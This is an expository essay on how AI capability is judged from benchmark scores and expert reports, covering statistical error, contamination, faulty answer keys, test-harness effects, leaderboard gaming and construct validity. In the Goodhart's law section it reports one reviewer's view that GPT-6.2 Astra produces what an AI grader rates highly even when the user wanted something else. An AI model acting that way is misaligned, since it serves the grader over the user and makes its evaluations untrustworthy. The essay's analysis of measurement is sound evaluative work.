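# Benchmark scores and expert experience as evidence of general intelligence in AI

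## Benchmark scores, expert reports and what they are meant to show

People usually judge how capable an AI model is by two kinds of evidence. One is the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. The other is the expert report, in which a specialist uses the model on problems from their own field and describes how it did. People often use both to argue that a model has or lacks general intelligence, but the two don't always support the same conclusion.

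Theoretical physics in autumn 2026 provides an example of both benchmark scores and expert reports. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 50 research-level problems that physicists had solved but never published, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Tabarrok (2026) reported in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. A month earlier, in *Is Physics Dead?*, the Yale physicist John Sous (2026) had described what it is like to use such models for a week on a hard problem. He wrote that within a research project, frontier models still drift, make inconsistent choices, forget work already established and often struggle to find the next meaningful step.

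According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), a team including Sous re-graded six physics benchmarks and found that only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were real errors of physics. Scores that had been as low as 30% rose as high as 94% after the team fixed the flawed questions.

Both accounts can be true. A benchmark problem is already posed and has an answer that can be checked, while Sous thinks the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter. *TheoPhysEval* also discusses why AI agents have so far led no breakthroughs in theoretical physics despite solving problems so well. The comparison is slightly loose, though, because Sous was describing frontier models in general, not the configuration of Astra that scored 98%.

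### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has items (the individual tasks or questions), a scoring rule, a test setup and usually a public leaderboard. The test setup, often called a harness, covers the prompts, tools, software and spending limit under which the model works. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists slightly different parts for the older kind of benchmark, which also supplied training data. Its example is MNIST, where each item is a small image of a handwritten digit and the score is the share of digits that a model identifies. Language models have already been trained on much of the internet before they are tested, so benchmarks for them mostly no longer supply training data. The setup matters much more for these models because they can run code and spend money while they work.

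*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, nearly all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To score a point, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of the proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

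OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers the setters already know. The two benchmarks have almost the same name, but a percentage means very little unless one knows what the problems are. The 3% is arguably the more impressive result, since professional mathematicians had failed to settle those two conjectures.

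A benchmark score can depend as much on the setup as on the test items. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, as reporting 63% for Astra under one setup and 99% under another. A score therefore reflects both the model and the setup, and a comparison between two models is fair only if their setups were comparable.

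### Why the field came to rely on scores

Benchmarks grew out of AI researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. The students did not come close, and neither did anyone else for a long time. The main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was left with no good way to tell whether its funding was producing progress. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, DARPA settled on a procedure of picking a concrete problem, giving everyone the same data, and judging each system on examples its builders had not seen.

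Benchmark results could cast doubt on a whole research programme or draw researchers to one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that on a 1987 DARPA benchmark, the best AI systems for turning speech into text could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and much of the field moved to neural networks. From then on, researchers mostly justified new methods by beating the best previous score. Benchmarks are "the mistake that made machine learning", according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on them.

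DARPA turned to narrow, concrete problems to get away from grand claims about general intelligence, but people now cite scores on such problems to support those claims.

### What an expert report consists of

Expert reports have no standard format, but a useful one includes which problems the expert tried, which model they used, how much they helped it and how they checked its answers. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) covers much of this. Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, asks language models for references, explanations, code, counterexamples and proofs. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi gives it to two or three other models, asks them to find the flaw, and then reads it critically. Agreement among the models doesn't count as confirmation, because their errors are not independent. The tools have changed how Idrissi works, but they write mathematics badly, and Idrissi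 has seen little evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results should organise a paper.

No benchmark mentioned so far would have detected that last weakness. But Idrissi doesn't say how many arguments held up, and writes about "the models" in general, so a reader can't tie the weakness to a particular version.

Most expert reports are informal evaluations, meaning judgements reached through use, without fixed tasks, a scoring rule or a comparison group. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026) estimates being around 50% more productive at mathematics with AI. The estimate may well be right, but it is a personal impression, with no comparison to the same work done without AI.

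Reports also age quickly. On 12 August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because at their speed they would then be producing far more results. He warned that the post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results OpenAI released eight weeks later on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them. Gowers's conclusion could still be true, since OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and most remained unsolved, but his argument for it is weaker than it was in August.

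### Three meanings of general intelligence

Part of the disagreement about what this evidence shows comes from the phrase "general intelligence", which people use for at least three different things.

Many people use "general intelligence" to mean broad competence, the ability to do many kinds of work well. The relevant evidence is performance across a wide range of tasks, including ones that are hard to grade. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, so the lower score doesn't prove a weakness. Broad competence also can't be inferred from the FrontierMath score alone.

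Others use "general intelligence" to mean efficiency at learning new tasks, which is roughly how François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence. Testing for this requires tasks the system has never seen and a measure of how much it practised. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects difficulty with open-ended real-world tasks.

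Researchers who study test scores may use "general intelligence" to mean a common factor behind many abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of that correlation. To find such a factor in AI, researchers need the scores of many models on many different tests. They also need a reason to think the factor is an ability rather than, say, the amount of computing power behind each model.

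These need not occur together. A system could be competent at a thousand tasks because its developers trained it on each one, and still be slow to learn a new one. A general factor could appear among models that are all rather weak, since it describes how scores vary together, not how high they are.

### From a score to general intelligence

Getting from a score to any of these conclusions takes several steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow their method from psychological testing, write the general form as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They set out the steps up to a named ability, and the claim about general intelligence adds one more:

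1. The model would score about the same on new items of the same kind.
2. It would do about as well on other tests of the same ability.
3. It has the ability that the benchmark is named after.
4. It has general intelligence.

A benchmark measures a model's average error over n items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far apart they are. People want to use this average to estimate the expected error on new items. The estimate is good if the benchmark items are independent of the model, are a random sample of the problems in question, and are numerous enough. Fifty items is a small sample, so even if the physics problems were chosen at random, 49 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

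A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, their answers or close variants were in the model's training data, so the model may have memorised a right answer. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the physicist Suvrat Raju began the work that led to *TheoPhysEval* by giving a model a problem he had solved but never published. If he had posted the solution online, a correct answer would have been much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

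Whether benchmark results carry over to other tests is an empirical question, and for ImageNet they carried over only in part. When researchers collected new photographs by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings generalize better than absolute scores. That finding is about image classifiers and may not hold for language models on other subjects.

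A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once it is saturated, meaning that they all score close to the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Terminal-Bench Science still separates five of the same models, with scores from 21.4% to 64.6%.

How well a benchmark score supports a claim about the ability it is named for depends on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures that ability. A classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out correct answers with a hoof, a case mentioned in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A psychologist found that the horse was watching for small, unconscious movements by the questioner and stopped tapping when they came, so the test wasn't measuring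 arithmetic even though the answers were correct.

A physics score is only weak evidence about general intelligence in any of the three senses. The test covers one field, its problems resemble work the model has read about, and a single test can't reveal a factor common to many tests.

### From one person's experience to a claim about the model

Like a benchmark score, an expert report supports a claim about general intelligence only through several inferences. The report describes what happened when one person used a model on certain problems. The reader then has to accept that the expert judged and remembered those episodes correctly, that the model would do the same on other problems and for other users, that this adds up to an ability in the field, and that this ability is evidence about the model as a whole.

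The inference to other problems is probably the weakest. Experts choose what to try and, later, what to write about. Reporting bias, which arises when people publish successes more often than failures, makes the model look better by an unknown amount, roughly as contamination does with benchmark scores. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The opposite bias is also possible, since people may report a blunder because it is striking.

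Whether other users would get the same results as an expert depends on their skill. An experienced mathematician may steer a model away from dead ends without noticing, and a beginner with the same model would get less out of it. Generalizing from an expert's results to other fields is riskier still. Marcus suspects that recent models do best where answers can be verified. If he is right, enthusiastic reports from mathematicians and programmers are a poor guide to how a model would do in management or history.

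### Three checks on a novelty claim

A novelty claim, that a model produced a previously unknown result or idea, can avoid some of these problems, because one real case is enough to show that a model could do it at least once. But the result must be correct, it must be new, and the model must have produced it, and a claim can meet two of these conditions without meeting the third.

Correctness is easiest to establish in mathematics. Of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Idrissi points out that even with a formal proof, someone must check that the formal statement expresses the intended mathematics. Most other fields have nothing like Lean, so checking a result may take an experiment or a long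 argument among specialists.

A correct result may be less new than its announcement suggests. In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems and stated that none had seen progress on its main result for at least ten years. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) found that the company later replaced this with a milder sentence about long-standing open problems, mainly because of two of the results. One was a bound on how densely spheres can be packed in very high dimensions. The bound was a genuine mathematical result, but the claim about the problem's history had to be withdrawn. It is harder to judge whether an idea is new than whether a result is. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a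 repackaged one.

Announcements often leave unclear how much of the work the model did and how much people contributed. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI then announced that Astra had "helped establish" a bound of 186, a phrase that could describe almost any division of labour. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI included its staff's prompts with only ten of the results it released in October. For the others, an outsider can't tell from the proof alone whether the model found the key idea or a mathematician suggested it.

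## How a benchmark score is produced and what can distort it

To produce a benchmark score, someone chooses the items, writes an answer key or grading software, runs the model in a test setup, averages the results and decides which average to publish. Every step can introduce error, and using more items removes only some of it.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a few of the questions its builders could have asked, and another equally good set would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool of similar ones. The standard error measures how far the score on the draw is likely to be from the score on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

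SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true value in about 95% of such draws.

Suppose a model scores 90% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. The six models in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra are only 3.4 points apart on this benchmark. If each model answered every question once, the margin of error on the difference between the best and the worst is about 4.6 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

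The formula fails for small benchmarks and very high scores. Applied to Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 on *TheoPhysEval*, it gives a range of 94% to 102%, although no score can exceed 100%. For a perfect score, it gives zero error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites Bowyer and colleagues' finding that such ranges are unreliable for benchmarks of a few hundred items or fewer. Many of the hardest benchmarks are that small.

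Some of the error comes from the model, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of items:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Running the model many times and averaging reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Answering each item twice cuts the total variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but further repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. A developer's error bars that show only the spread between repeated runs are therefore too narrow as a guide to how the model would do on new items.

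Data noise doesn't matter if people care about the particular items rather than a wider ability. Wang gives important open problems as an example. GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős conjectures, which is an achievement regardless of how it would have done on others. But its 3% score is a very rough estimate of how often it can solve open problems in general.

### Comparing two models item by item

Models tend to find the same items hard. If two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols,

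Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two models succeed on the same items. Working out an error bar for each model separately and then combining them leaves out the last term, so it usually makes the difference look less certain than it is.

Readers need the results for each item, not just the totals, to judge whether a small gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. Suppose one model gets 178 of 198 items right and another gets 184. If the second solved everything the first did plus six more, it is probably better, because equally good models would split those six items 6 to 0 in either direction only about once in 32 times. But the same totals could arise if the models disagreed on 30 items, with the second right on 18 and the first right on 12. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about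 36% of the time.

Wang calculates how large a gap between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, when the models get about half of them right. With separate error bars, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

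Miller gives an invented example of how total scores can mislead. One model leads another by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, but trails it by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. When the models are compared item by item, only the lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though it is the smallest of the three differences.

### Items that come from the same source

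The standard error formula also assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage or many variants of one problem. A model that understands a passage will probably get most of the questions about it right. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

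Qiu measured how much scores vary when problems share a template, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Statisticians estimate the increase in variance with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Here m was 10 and ρ was about 0.74, so the estimated variance was 7.7 times as large, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The ordinary 95% range, which treats the problems as unrelated, contained the true score only about half the time.

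Real programming tasks are less alike. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu found that drawing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

### Faulty items and unreliable graders

A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, long among the most quoted general-knowledge benchmarks, contain errors. Its own audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on a culture test to 18.2% on a medical one, and about half of the removed items had the wrong answer marked as correct. The audit may have undercounted faulty items, because it could not detect one if all the chosen models gave the marked answer.

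Error rates in benchmark tasks differ a lot between fields. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 38.4% in professional work. The automated auditor also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the difference is plausible, because a mathematics question often has one numerical answer, while a professional task may depend on unstated assumptions. A medical score therefore probably deserves less trust than a mathematics score.

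Auditors can't have experts re-read every question, so they use statistics to choose which ones to check. A question is suspicious if, for example, strong models fail it more often than weak ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such unusual patterns in nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the questions they sent to experts were faulty. Using a related method, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81% of flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

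Faulty items often make models look worse than they are. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a re-check of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had contained errors. This agrees with the re-grading of physics benchmarks by Sous's team.

Badly written questions may lower some models' scores more than others', which can change the ranking. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an audit tool, BenchMarker, whose developers found that removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. The removed questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so bad writing isn't necessarily the cause. When language models rewrote flawed questions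 from one benchmark to fix them, BenchMarker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

When answers are too open-ended to check against an answer key, developers often have another language model grade them. The grade depends on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that include this variation. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Grading more answers with the same judge and instructions makes the result look more precise but doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge and wording.

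### Contamination and the case of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination tends to raise scores, unlike faulty items, which tend to lower them. In an early attempt to measure it, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024, a set of new school mathematics problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark, GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. The method still works, but those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how contaminated current scores are.

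Items with wrong answer keys can help reveal contamination. A model that is good at a subject should disagree with a wrong key, so a model that repeatedly agrees with wrong keys is suspicious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses this agreement to find models that may have trained on a benchmark or been tuned too closely to it.

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI programming. A model receives a description of a real bug in open-source software and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. To build this version of SWE-bench in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, then kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

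OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.

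The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models seemed to have memorised parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the parameter's introduction in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced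 details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

This is much stronger evidence than finding the test items online, since a public item may not have been in a model's training data. But OpenAI chose the most striking cases to publish, and they don't show how many points each model gained. The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix.

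Keeping the items secret is a more reliable defence. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests report top scores only on tasks they have not published, partly for this reason. But outsiders can't check those tasks for faults.

### What the test setup adds

Even when test items are sound and kept secret, a score depends on the setup, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the benchmark in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

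The standard and adapted setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long records to fit in its working memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. A quoted score for this model on this benchmark could therefore be as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9%.

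OpenAI had raised the issue in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software at the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

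The setup can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. The table below combines figures from Faisal and ARC Prize. ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model without naming the setup, but its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is far above that model's standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapted setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
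| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the standard setup and third on the adapted ones. The adapted scores are so close to the maximum that their order means little, but the top-ranked model still differs from column to column.

Comparing a standard score with an adapted one makes progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in July, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with its adapted score of 99.9%. On the standard setup, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the higher figure, but the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory settings when it scored 38.3% on the public games, so most of the rise from 38.3%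 to 99.9% probably came from the newer model.

ARC Prize defended the standard setup, The Decoder reported, arguing that leaving out any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its customers use them that way. The adapted score is probably more useful for choosing a product. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but even a minimal setup puts models that rely on stored reasoning at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

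### Goodhart's law and the choice of what to publish

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and work to raise those scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For instance, a score may at first be a good sign of programming ability because the two go together in most models. But if developers can raise the score more easily than the ability, competition will favour the easier way, and the score will rise faster than the ability.

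This can happen without cheating. A developer can write thousands of practice problems in the format of a well-known test, and the model will learn the format along with some of the subject. The developer can also reward a model in training for pleasing an automated grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. That is one user's judgement, but Goodhart's law would predict it.

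A developer can also raise its published score without improving any model, by testing many versions and announcing only the best. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

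Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, each with an independent random error in its score, and publishes the highest score. The best of ten will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level, and the best of 27 about 2. If the standard error were 2 points, the company that tested 27 versions would gain about 4 points from luck. In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, but the published score is still likely to be too high. The ordinary error bar doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the score wasn't selected for being high.

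Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received far more of the leaderboard's data than others, which they could use to train models to suit voters' tastes. Messing estimates from Chatbot Arena data that designing the evaluation to reduce error from the judges and their instructions would leave about 43% less room for gaming.

### Whether rankings can be trusted when scores can't

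It is surprising that benchmarks have been useful despite so many sources of error. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms. In theory, researchers should have locked the test items away, but they put them online and competed on the same ones for years. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks can still rank models correctly even when the scores are misleading.

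The evidence that model rankings carry over between benchmarks comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do better on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web pictures, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures didn't carry over, just as they hadn't with the re-collected ImageNet photographs, so Hardt regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

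This is a good answer to some of the problems above. A faulty item that lowers every model's score by a point doesn't change their order, and neither does a test that is slightly too easy for everyone. But this doesn't help with errors that affect some models more than others, and Hardt thinks these have become much more serious with language models.

Everyone in the ImageNet contests trained on the same pictures, but language model developers choose their own huge collections of text and mostly don't disclose them. Some collections contain far more material resembling a given test than others. Hardt calls training on such material "training on the test task". It is a broader problem than contamination, because the training data can include thousands of similar questions without including the real ones. He compares it to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by preparing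 more, so the results rank their ability wrongly even if neither saw the questions in advance.

Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same practice material just before the test. He tried this with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer language models had been beating older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. After equal preparation, that advantage largely disappeared on the two benchmarks they studied, which suggests that much of the apparent progress per unit of computing had come from practice. The models were small by today's standards, so the result doesn't show that recent progress is an illusion. The remedy is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because outsiders usually can't retrain them freely.

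Rankings that combine many tests can also change when weak models are added, even if the leading models stay the same. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank over three tests. Model A comes first on two tests and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that test. A's average rank becomes 2, so B now leads. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this kind can reorder the top contenders. More varied tests make the combined ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes, so the benchmarks that cover the widest range of abilities may also have the least stable rankings.

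## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

Suppose a benchmark has a correct answer key, secret questions and a large sample, so a model's score of 90% is accurate. If the benchmark is called "reasoning", people will conclude that the model reasons well and expect from it what they would expect from a person who reasons well, such as sound legal arguments. An accurate score doesn't justify these conclusions by itself. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what would justify them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies their three main answers to language models.

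### Three accounts of construct validity

Imagine the "reasoning" benchmark has 500 puzzles. Half are syllogisms and half are number sequences, such as finding the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A model solves 450 of the 500.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955, would ask how this score relates to other scores. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or anxiety. On their account, it gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human abilities, provides such a network for reasoning. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should also be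 unrelated to emotional intelligence.

To check the puzzle benchmark, researchers would give many models tests of all three abilities and calculate the correlations, r, between the scores:

r(reasoning, working memory) should be clearly above 0

r(reasoning, emotional intelligence) should be close to 0

They would also check whether the puzzles cover the kinds of reasoning the theory includes. The imaginary benchmark fails this check because it has no planning problems. One model's score of 90% isn't enough to establish any of this, because calculating a correlation requires scores from many models.

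If the correlations differ from what a theory of human abilities predicts, it is hard to tell whether the tests are poor or the theory doesn't fit language models. Some studies, for example, have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. In that case, "reasoning" would mean something different when applied to a model, and readers who took it in the ordinary sense would be misled.

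Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test or the ways they use it. Suppose an accountancy firm wants to use puzzle scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. It has to argue that the model would do as well on new puzzles, that models good at puzzles are also good at tax forms, and that choosing by this score is a sensible policy. For the last step, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the policy reflect the real costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful wider effects. Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one step does.

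The weakest step in the firm's argument is the inference from performance on puzzles to performance on tax forms, which it could test by giving several models a hundred old tax returns. A magazine that wants a model to solve the puzzles it prints needs almost no further argument to rely on the same score. The score can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Freiesleben objects that this account does little to explain what reasoning is. The firm could learn which model to buy without learning whether any of the models reasons.

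The third account is causal, and its best-known defender is the psychologist Denny Borsboom. On this account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. The arithmetic tests given to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, fail this condition because the questioner's movements caused the right answers. To show that the puzzle benchmark meets the condition, researchers would have to find whatever does the reasoning inside a model and show that changing it changes the score. Freiesleben argues that research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

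The causal account would rule out almost every benchmark of a broad ability if it were applied strictly. It is more useful for rejecting a claim that a score measures an ability than for establishing one. If researchers can show that a model's right answers come from memorised solutions, they can conclude that the score doesn't measure reasoning, even without a theory of reasoning.

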